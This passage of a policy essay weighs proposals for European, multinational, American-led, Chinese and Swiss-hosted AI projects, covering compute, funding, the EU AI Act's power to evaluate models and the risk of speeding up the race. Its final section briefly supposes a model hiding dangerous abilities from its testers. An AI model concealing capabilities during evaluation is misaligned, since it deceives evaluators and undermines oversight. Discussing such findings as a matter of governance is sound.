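- **October:** EuroHPC moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026).
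- **By 5 November:** it gave bidders for the four smaller sites until 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that national governments needed more time to complete their budget procedures.
- **Late November:** it gave bidders for the three larger sites until 30 December, so that they could finish their proposals (El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*).

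Companies often submit large bids at the last moment, so the lack of bids in October isn't alarming by itself. The budget delays are a worse sign for a multinational project, because these governments all belong to the EU and had supported the plan for more than a year, yet could not commit their money on time.

The later stages also lack firm funding, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which reports that only €1 billion of the EU's promised €5 billion is available now. The EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) states that most of the public funding will come from the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028 and is still being negotiated by governments. Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* adds that the Commission originally wanted to invest €20 billion, twice the €10 billion now on offer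 from the EU and national budgets together.

The first phase alone would change Europe's position less than the headlines suggest. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports minimum chip counts that add up to about 220,000 across seven sites. xAI had nearly as many at one site in 2025. The second phase would bring the total to at least 600,000, if it is funded.

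Bidders also doubt that there will be enough customers. Fakti.bg reports that very few companies want to rent chips to train their own models. The call requires each site to divide its capacity equally between training models and running them, but industry experts put demand at 30% for training and 70% for running them. A joint project could help, since a body that rented thousands of chips for years would be the kind of customer these sites lack. Draghi similarly argues that investors won't finance a data centre without long contracts, and that private demand in Europe is scattered among millions of companies.

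If EuroHPC signs contracts in spring 2027, the sites could open as late as autumn 2028, because bidders have up to 18 months to start operating. xAI reported that it installed its first 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days.

### EUROPA's planned model

The Commission has meanwhile supported a large model more directly. In June 2026 it chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, as winner of its Frontier AI Grand Challenge. Pala (2026) reports that the consortium will build an open model that works in all 24 official EU languages and has more than 400 billion parameters, a scale the Commission associates with the world's most advanced systems. Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* (2026) describes the prize as up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year.

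The number of parameters is a poor measure of a model's quality. Llama 3.1 was already that large in 2024, and DeepSeek's V3 was larger. A model's ability also depends on the amount and quality of its training data, and on how its developers train it after it has learned to predict text.

EUROPA probably has enough compute to finish such a model. Domyn's 5,760 chips could supply about 50 million GPU-hours in a year, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1, and they are newer than Meta's. The public prize is 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity. If EuroHPC's machines had 100,000 AI chips in total, that would be 2,500 chips, less than half of what Domyn already owns.

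The consortium could therefore produce a useful model, especially for Maltese, Latvian and other languages that American companies have little commercial reason to prioritise. Ministries and hospitals could run it on their own computers, and no foreign government could switch it off. But an Indian or Brazilian government would get little from a model built around 24 European languages, and could download the weights without joining the consortium.

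### Open-weight models

Some advocates think Europe doesn't need to match the leading companies because open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, aren't far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the leaders by about three months on average. A joint project could start with an open-weight model and use its own compute to improve it, which costs far less than training a new one.

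The estimate is an average over many tests, and a model can do well on tests and still be much less reliable at long, difficult tasks. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. If their developers stopped publishing the weights, the project would be left with an ageing model and little experience of training a new one. European ministries might also hesitate, for security reasons, to build on Chinese models.

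A lag of only a few months would weaken the case for joining a European project, because a government content with a slightly older model can already download one for free. It would join only for something that downloading doesn't provide, such as staff who know how to train a model, a guaranteed supply of new versions, or influence over what the model learns.

The order that cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026 gave governments a reason to want a guaranteed supply of AI models. How good a backup model must be depends on its use. A model a year behind the newest could still translate documents or help a tax office, but it would be less effective at defending a power grid against an attacker using the newest one.

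### Top researchers

Europe's supporters also point to talent. Abecassis and colleagues calculate that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They believe these countries could "call home" leading researchers by offering a persuasive vision, enough resources and an ethical approach.

The figure includes researchers who either "come from or work in" the countries counted, so a French scientist at a company in California counts towards the 87, as does an Indian one at Stanford. It shows how many leading researchers a multinational project might appeal to, but not how many would come. Citation counts also favour people who publish academic papers, while some of the people who know most about training frontier models work for companies that publish little.

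A few have moved, including Yann LeCun, the French computer scientist who led AI research at Meta. He left the company in late 2025 and founded a new one in Paris. He doesn't seem to think talent alone is enough. In November 2026, he and 58 other scientists and founders from all 27 EU states asked EU leaders for a dedicated AI budget. IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026) quotes their letter: "We cannot win a heavyweight fight with featherweight budgets." Bernhard Schölkopf, who sits on EFAI's advisory committee, also signed.

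Researchers choose jobs for computing power and colleagues as well as pay. EFAI could attract scientists who want to publish freely and try ideas that companies won't fund, but it would lose those who want to train the largest models. This is a reasonable basis for a research laboratory. It resembles CERN's early years, when a new machine drew physicists to Geneva, but EFAI has not yet promised a machine that its researchers couldn't find elsewhere.

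### Methods beyond language models

EFAI's founders may not need the most chips, because they plan to work on models of the physical world and new training methods. If today's language models reach a limit, the leading companies' advantage in scale would matter less.

Small amounts of computing power have produced major advances. In 2017 Google researchers trained the first transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, on eight chips in three and a half days. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics chips over a few weeks. AlphaFold 2's developers won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. EFAI's allowance would cover a great many experiments of that size.

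But Google could use both discoveries quickly because it already had money, engineers and data centres. EFAI has promised open science, so an American company could read about a successful method and train a much larger version before EFAI did. Large companies also study models of the physical world. EFAI would still have made a valuable discovery, but its members might not own the best system based on it.

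Outside governments would also find it hard to justify paying for an uncertain advance. They might pay if their own scientists took part and learned the methods early. EFAI's approach therefore suits a research partnership among states with strong universities better than a project that must deliver a product.

### Pooled resources

Abecassis and colleagues would address the cost problem by including more countries. They think Europe and other bridge powers would probably have enough compute between them, counting planned and easily obtainable capacity, to produce frontier models in the next few years. They expect that the partners would probably have to invest much more to keep up after that.

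Their own estimates put only about 5% of world compute outside the United States, China and the EU, which limits what pooling could achieve. A coalition of the EU and all those countries would hold a tenth of the total. That would still be plenty for one training run if the coalition could use the chips together. But companies own most of the chips, rent them to customers and keep them in many countries, so governments would have to outbid those customers or build new sites.

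Partners could pool new money more easily than existing chips. The €30–35 billion over three years that the Centre for Future Generations proposes would probably buy one leading cluster at 2028 prices, which Abecassis and colleagues put at more than $20 billion, and leave something for staff and electricity. That would pay for one serious attempt, but the partners would have to buy new chips every few years to stay near the front.

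Keynes mentions a much higher estimate, roughly €800 billion over three years, for building a European frontier model, and compares the idea to her own dreams of becoming an Olympic sprinter. That is too much for training one model, so it presumably includes the data centres, power and chips needed to match a whole industry. The gap between the two estimates shows how much the cost depends on the goal. A few dozen billion euros might buy one competitive model, but it would not make Europe the equal of the United States in AI.

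Pooling also needs partners willing to choose Europe. The European Council on Foreign Relations warns that investors from the Gulf and Asia have little reason to choose it while it depends on America for chips, cloud services and the price of compute. Europe attracted Canada to EuroHPC by offering researchers faster supercomputers, rather than better models than American companies sell.

### What a frontier project needs

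Members of a frontier project would expect a model good enough to replace the ones they buy now. The project would need tens of thousands of the newest chips in one place within a year or two, but the first gigafactories probably won't open until 2028. The project would also have to protect the model's weights from theft.

Protecting model weights is expensive and difficult. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, described five levels of security for model weights and concluded that no developer could yet withstand a sustained effort by the most capable states. A multinational project would employ people from many countries, and the intelligence services of several of those countries would be interested in the result. Strict vetting would reduce the risk but drive away some of the foreign researchers the project was meant to attract.

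A frontier project whose model trailed the best American one by a year could still give its members engineers who had trained a large model, and a model they controlled. Some governments might consider that worth the cost. They would have to decide this before joining, because a project that promised the best model and delivered the tenth best would lose members at the first renewal.

### The EU's power to evaluate models

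A safety project needs far less compute. A model the size of Llama 3.1 can run on eight chips, so EFAI could run about 1,400 copies at once on its allowance, more than enough for large tests. Its researchers could study open-weight models without permission. They would need access to the leading companies' closed models, which the EU is in an unusually strong position to demand.

The EU's AI Act covers foreign developers too, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. The Commission would normally proceed in steps:

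1. The Commission asks the developer for documents and information about the model.
2. If the answers aren't enough to judge whether the developer obeys the law, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of national officials. It may also do so to investigate a "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An independent scientific panel can prompt such an investigation with a formal alert.
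3. The Commission may demand access through the connection that ordinary customers use or by other technical means, including the source code. It may appoint outside experts to carry out the tests.
4. If the developer refuses access, the Commission may fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Few governments can do this, because few have a market that companies would be so reluctant to leave. This is the best answer to a state asking what a European safety project offers.

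As of December 2026, four months after the power took effect, there was no sign that the Commission had used it. The Commission may not need to use it often, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed a voluntary code under which they report to the AI Office on the risks of their most powerful models, though Meta refused to sign.

The Commission may also lack the capacity for many evaluations. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million in total for outside help with testing, a small sum compared with the cost of building the models. Sixteen EU governments have not finished choosing the authority that will enforce their part of the Act, more than a year after the deadline, according to mitk.am. The Commission doesn't need these authorities to evaluate general-purpose models, but the delay suggests that governments have given the law less attention than their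 speeches imply.

The Commission's power to demand access to models has gaps that matter for research. It generally doesn't cover models still in development, even though some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during testing. A company can also keep a model out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its Llama models from the EU and blamed unclear regulation. And the Commission can demand access only to check compliance or investigate a risk, not for general scientific research.

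Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power comparable to the EU's, but in 2024 it and its American counterpart tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The companies agreed because they valued the institute's expertise and its relations with governments. Voluntary access can start earlier than the EU's, but a company can end it whenever the results are inconvenient. A safety project founded by both Britain and the EU would have access before release with companies' consent, and could fall back on EU law afterwards.

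### Sharing the results outside the EU

Non-EU members of a safety project would want to see the test results. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but Article 78 allows the Commission to share such information with regulators in third countries, where necessary, if the EU has a confidentiality arrangement with them. Canada's or Japan's regulator could receive confidential results once such an arrangement was signed. Countries that want to join but have no AI regulator would first have to create one or give the job to an existing body.

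The exception covers regulators, so it would not automatically let the Commission pass confidential results to an international laboratory. The Commission could instead appoint the laboratory's scientists as experts for a particular evaluation. The Act requires such experts to be competent and independent of AI companies, and those criteria don't mention nationality. The scientists would then work for the Commission under its rules and could not simply pass the findings to their governments.

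Under this arrangement, the laboratory would be working for the regulator, at least for that evaluation. Companies would be more careful about what they showed it at other times, and the treaty rule that could keep the project's findings from regulators would offer little protection. Non-EU members might also object that their scientists were helping to enforce a law they had no vote on.

It would be better to keep the Commission's legal power to order evaluations in reserve. The project would negotiate access, and all its members could see the results in an agreed form. The companies would know that if they refused, the Commission could order an evaluation on less convenient terms. They might still prefer the Commission to a laboratory with members from twenty countries, because the Commission must protect their secrets and can share them only with a few foreign regulators. The project could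 make its offer more attractive by restricting the most sensitive findings to a small testing team and giving members a common summary. Poorer members would gain from this too, because they could rely on the project's tests without carrying out their own.

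## Other founders and other designs

The last premise in the case for Europe is that nobody else would make a better founder. A government that finds Europe too slow or too close to Washington has four alternatives with serious backers: a group of middle powers acting together, an alliance led by the United States, the organisation that China launched in Shanghai in July 2026, and a small neutral host such as Switzerland.

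### Middle powers as joint founders

Abecassis and colleagues proposed the alternative closest to a European project in November 2025. The 29 authors include researchers from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Paris Peace Forum, which published the proposal. A South Korean academic and a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government also signed it. They argue in five steps:

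1. A state that can't train a frontier model must buy one or do without. If it buys, the supplier can copy its data, cut off the service and set the price. If it does without, its economy, science and armed forces fall behind.
2. Open-weight models would keep the state behind the leaders, and a national developer would cost too much for one country.
3. Several states can share the cost of training, and of data too. Most training data is public, but the labels that experts add to it are expensive, and each company now pays for its own.
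4. The partners needn't match American spending if they concentrate on methods that depend less on scale, as DeepSeek did, and on making models reliable.
5. If they never reach the frontier, they still gain datasets, experienced engineers and computers that they can use for other purposes.

The argument is weakest on open-weight models, which cost almost nothing to download. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that these models lag the leading ones by more than six months, though they also cite an estimate of three months for some abilities. They argue that licences can forbid military use and that governments will stop companies from publishing models that could help terrorists. The second point has been hard for a government to dismiss since Washington cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026. But Anthropic had never published those weights, and Washington can't stop Chinese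 companies from publishing theirs. Abecassis and colleagues also concede in a note that every route, including their own, in practice requires American-made chips, so members of their partnership would still depend on American suppliers even if they no longer needed American models.

They only sketch the institution. A few core facilities, fewer than there are members, would house the researchers and the largest computers. Governments could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and might receive licences to the models in proportion to what they gave. An appointed leadership would run the project with considerable freedom, and states that wanted a smaller role could join as research partners.

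The paper names no members or host, leaving those decisions to the founders. Japan, South Korea and India could therefore take part in choosing the sites and dividing the votes. Under the Centre for Future Generations' plan, they would apply later to a body whose founders could block any change to its expansion policy. An EDIC would guarantee EU states a majority of the votes, whatever the other members paid. Joint founders could also place one site outside the EU from the start, which would protect them in a dispute with the EU as a whole.

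Equal standing is harder to keep when contributions are unequal. Abecassis and colleagues cite Epoch AI's count of known computing clusters, in which the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China had 231,000 and the United States had 1,079,000. To close the gap, Abecassis and colleagues relied heavily on European plans, including five gigafactories that were due by 2027 but now look unlikely to open before 2028. Unless Canada, Japan or South Korea invested a great deal, the largest machines would probably be in Europe and under European law, regardless of which countries had signed the treaty first.

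On trust, the authors argue that a single state faces few internal constraints when it wants to withhold a model, whereas members with different interests would struggle to agree to cut a partner off. This difficulty protects a partner in a quarrel with one other member, but much less in a quarrel with the EU, whose governments might vote together.

### An alliance under American leadership

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues for an American-led project in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The founders would be the United States and allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. Chip companies and the main American AI developers would join them in a public–private partnership. The computers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them.

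Belfield models the AI project on the F-35 fighter aircraft programme, in which one American company leads, firms from allied countries make parts, and each country's access depends partly on what it pays. The AI project would begin with a pilot, in which governments would order the next generation of chips in advance and train one frontier model. If they liked the result, they would pay for the next cluster, and so on every year or two. Chipmakers could later sell their best chips to the project first, or only to the project, so that private developers would have to join it or build smaller models. Member countries would use the finished model over a network or receive the weights through licensed bodies. Belfield expects the clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

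He says the United States should lead because it has the leading companies, enough energy and the security agencies to protect the weights, and because its allies already share intelligence with it. It also needs those allies, because Dutch, Taiwanese, Japanese and South Korean firms dominate much of the chip supply chain. He argues that together they would be far enough ahead of China to spend time on testing instead of racing. China would also have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because Washington could not easily plan one in secret with a dozen partners.

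Belfield compares this alliance with a purely American state project and a private one on seven qualities. He ranks the alliance first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding rivalry, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second to the state project on security, and last on feasibility. He offers the rankings as a contribution to a debate rather than a result. They don't include a project that the allies run without the United States.

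Belfield discusses that option separately, as the allies' fallback. It could be built around European research money, with Dutch and East Asian chip firms, British and Canadian talent, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. The threat of doing this might persuade Washington to treat its allies properly. Belfield doubts that the allies would carry it out, because East Asian governments depend on American forces to defend them against China. He wrote this in September 2024. The order of June 2026 has since made the fallback more attractive, but Japan still depends on American forces for its defence.

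Belfield's plan gives allies little protection against the United States, which would make the decisions after notifying or consulting them. Allies could object or leave, but if they left they could not take their money or the model with them. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and that the United States refused them access to the atomic bomb after the war. More recently, in 2019, the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air defence system, although Turkish firms made parts of the aircraft and Turkey had already paid for some of the jets.

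American leadership need not take this form. When governments founded the satellite consortium Intelsat in 1964, an American company held 61% of the votes. Other members pressed for change, and rules that took effect in 1973 capped any member's vote at 40%. The United States had a reason to compromise, since a worldwide telephone network needs partners in other countries. It also needs its allies' chip industries, but it can already buy their products, so it may have less reason to compromise over an AI project.

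### China's organisation in Shanghai

Of the proposals for a new international AI body, only China's has a founding treaty and a list of members. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. He warned of an AI "monopoly" and presented the new body as one where any country could have a seat, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

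Caixin Global (2026) reports that the organisation stands outside the UN system and that its founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. Most of the other founders are African or Asian countries. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries had signed by the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. This brought the total to 37 signatories in just over two weeks. Neither the United States nor any EU country was among them.

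WAICO's work has little in common with CERN's. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by RCC, a regional body of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source development. WAICO also aims to give countries more access to AI technology. Its members have not agreed to train a model together or build a shared computing centre. WAICO therefore competes with Europe mainly for influence over standards and the loyalty of governments.

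It offers developing countries things that European bodies don't. A government can join without first paying into an EU programme or showing that it is necessary to Europe's digital targets. Members can also download Chinese open-weight models and run them in their own countries, so they don't have to trust a data centre in Shanghai. UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the launch and said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table." A Tanzanian minister who wants training for engineers and a say in technical standards has good reason to join.

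But China proposed the organisation, hosts it and has by far the largest AI industry among its members. A government that joined to avoid depending on the United States would be tying itself to China instead. American companies are also very unlikely to let a body in Shanghai test their unreleased models, so WAICO could hardly become the place where the United States and China examine each other's work.

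Signing up to WAICO doesn't seem to have committed governments to one side. Kazakhstan signed the Nordic appeal at the UN two months later. Serbia is due to host an antenna of Europe's supercomputer network, and Brazil is an associate member of CERN. Indonesia and Vietnam joined WAICO in the same year that survey respondents from both countries preferred the EU as a partner for hedging between the great powers. These governments join several groups, and joining China's requires little of them. Europe's early lead in supercomputers does little for a country that cannot yet apply to use them.

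### Switzerland and other small hosts

The Swiss option is older than most of the others. In *A Neutral Hub for AI Research* (2019), Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Andreas Wenger of ETH Zurich proposed an international centre for basic AI research and suggested basing it in Switzerland. They wanted governments to act before AI research became mainly an instrument of national power, using a neutral site to keep it open.

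In January 2024, the Swiss government launched a smaller project, the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), at the World Economic Forum in Davos, with ETH Zurich and EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. The partners include Finland's national computing centre, a European network of machine-learning researchers and Data Science Africa, which trains and connects African researchers. ICAIN aims to give scientists who lack computing power, especially those in poorer countries, access to machines, data and expertise for work on problems such as hunger and climate change.

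ICAIN resembles IIASA more than CERN, because its partners are mostly research institutions. African scientists can therefore take part without waiting for their governments to negotiate association with an EU programme. The arrangement requires little trust, since the network uses computers that its partners already run and doesn't hold the weights of a frontier model. The network also gives member governments no vote on anything that would matter much to Washington or Beijing.

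Switzerland can contribute computing power and experience in training models, as well as a location. Its Alps supercomputer in Lugano has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, nearly as many as EFAI's planned allowance would keep in use. In 2025 the two universities and the national supercomputing centre used it to train Apertus, an open model with up to 70 billion parameters, and published the weights and details of the training data. Apertus is well short of the frontier, but it shows that a small country can train a model openly.

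Switzerland would have one clear advantage over Germany or France as host of a larger project, because EU sanctions and court orders don't apply there automatically, although the government may choose to adopt the sanctions, as it did in 2022. It would still need American chips. Swiss law also lets 50,000 citizens demand a referendum on joining an international organisation, so the government could not guarantee partners that it would ratify a new treaty quickly. Switzerland would not have to pay for most of the project. It hosts CERN but provides only a small share of the budget.

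Singapore is the obvious non-European alternative. In April 2025 it gathered more than 100 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Their "Singapore Consensus" covered how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and keep control of them after release. Singapore has good relations with both the United States and China, but it has so little land and spare electricity that it restricted new data centres for several years. These shortages would rule out a large frontier cluster but not a testing laboratory.

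### The designs compared

| Design | Founders | Host and control | Purpose | Cost | Answer to distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European body, as the Centre for Future Generations plans it | EU and EEA states, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | Europe; founders have a veto over expansion policy | Safety research, later possibly frontier models | €30–35 billion over three years | Published entry criteria and security tiers |
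| Multinational partnership (Abecassis and colleagues) | Middle powers, still to be chosen | A few shared sites; joint control | Frontier models and reliability | More than $20 billion for a leading cluster in 2028 | Members with different interests restrain each other |
| American-led alliance (Belfield) | United States, allies and companies | United States; Washington decides | Frontier models | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Consultation and a right to leave |
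| WAICO | 29 countries at signing, 37 by the end of July 2026 | Shanghai | Standards, access, open-source development | No figure announced at the launch | Open entry, no democracy test |
| ICAIN | Swiss government and research institutions | Switzerland, with computers in partner countries | Computing time for researchers | Small; uses existing machines | Open research, no weights to seize |

No founder is best for every state. An American-led alliance would probably give Canada or Japan the strongest models but the least say over them. A partnership of equals would suit both better, but no government has committed to one. Europe, however, already has supercomputers, a legal body that admitted Canada, and money on offer for new sites. The Shanghai organisation and ICAIN are more accessible to Tanzania or Laos than anything in Brussels. Anyone who mainly wants American and Chinese scientists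 to work together would do better to start in Geneva or Singapore.

Europe's claim is therefore strongest as one of several founders of a middle-power project. The European and multinational plans also share some supporters. Holger Hoos, who called with Irgens for a treaty-based European laboratory, also co-wrote the multinational proposal. European governments could offer their existing machines and write the rules jointly with Canada, Japan and South Korea. They would have to give up the majority that an EDIC guarantees them, a large concession for governments that want "sovereign" European research.

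### Does another frontier project speed up the race?

Some people concerned about catastrophic risks from AI oppose every frontier design, whoever founds it. Developers already rush because they fear a rival will release a model first, and a well-funded public competitor would give them another reason to cut testing short. If that competitor published its methods, it would also help every other developer.

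A public project would also give governments a stronger motive to resist future AI rules than they have now, because they would own a frontier model outright. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act and proposed codes of conduct instead. At the time, France had Mistral to protect and Germany had Aleph Alpha. The EU adopted binding rules anyway.

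The size of the effect depends on how good the project is. A laboratory a year behind the American companies would hardly change their plans, and might even slow them slightly by hiring their researchers. Belfield worries instead that a separate allied project would withhold talent and chip technology from the United States and so shorten the American lead over China, which he wants to use for safety work. That would matter only if the leader really used its lead for safety. His alliance is designed to encourage this, but the companies in it would still want to profit from new models.

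#### One project and a pause everywhere else

The most radical design allows only one frontier project. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most tasks). Its members would forbid all other advanced AI development on their territory. Developers would have nobody left to race against, and one secure facility would be easier to inspect than several companies. Brundage's proposal to merge the existing frontier efforts follows a similar logic.

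Others who share the worry think even a joint laboratory would come too early. They want governments first to agree on limits that no developer may cross, and then to set up an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. They think the world needs enforcement more than research, so a European laboratory would consume money and political attention without stopping anyone. They also expect that the laboratory politicians actually fund will be another company-like developer trying to catch up.

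Both plans need the consent of the United States and China, which Europe can't give for them. Belfield considers a joint US–Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, because each side would fear espionage. His own plan would gradually reduce the number of Western projects by giving the alliance first claim on the best chips. It would exclude China, and he accepts that Beijing could feel threatened. Europe has no leading developer to close down, but it has some influence over a pause because nobody can build new factories for the most advanced chips without ASML's machines. The Dutch government would need to be sure that a pause bound everyone before it used that influence.

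#### Bargaining power for smaller states

Abecassis and colleagues think a third centre of frontier AI would make its members stronger and the world safer. A good model, even if not the best, would give its owners something to offer in negotiations and make it harder for Washington or Beijing to write the rules alone. If researchers preferred to work for a responsible project, companies might also have to act more responsibly to keep them.

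Britain's nuclear history gives this argument some support. After the United States ended their wartime cooperation in 1946, Britain built its own weapons and tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957. Washington resumed close nuclear cooperation in 1958. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had also made the Americans keener to work with allies, so the bomb doesn't fully explain the change, but Britain had more to bargain with than in 1946. France, which Washington did not help in the same way, tested its own bomb in 1960.

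The example also shows a drawback, since the world gained two more nuclear arsenals. A model strong enough to win significant concessions from Washington would also be strong enough to compete with American companies and speed up the race. Supporters of a third centre therefore can't fully answer the objection about racing, and have to argue that a fairer division of power is worth some extra speed.

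Middle powers could also bargain with their role in the chip supply chain. South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need, Japan supplies essential chemicals and equipment, and the Netherlands has ASML. In return for reliable supplies, these governments could ask for access to American models or the right to test them, without having to train any models themselves. However, they would be putting pressure on the United States, which protects them, and Belfield finds the same weakness in their fallback plan.

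#### Safety research alone

A third group would avoid the race by not building frontier models at all. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses four possible bodies, including an AI Safety Project modelled on large scientific collaborations. The project would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models to work out how to make the models safe, while companies went on building them.

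The proposal has its own drawbacks. Safety researchers who joined it would leave the companies, where they can influence a model before its release. Some safety work also makes models more useful. Researchers developed training with human feedback partly to make AI systems follow people's intentions, and OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which set off much of the present race. A safety project would therefore still speed up the race somewhat, though much less than a new frontier developer with its own product would.

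Its findings would also not be binding. If a laboratory in Geneva discovered that a model could hide dangerous abilities from its testers, it could publish the result and hope that the developer acted. Neither ICAIN nor the Shanghai organisation could compel an American company to respond. The European Commission could act on such a finding under the AI Act, provided the company sold the model in Europe, even if the safety project were based mainly in Switzerland or Singapore.
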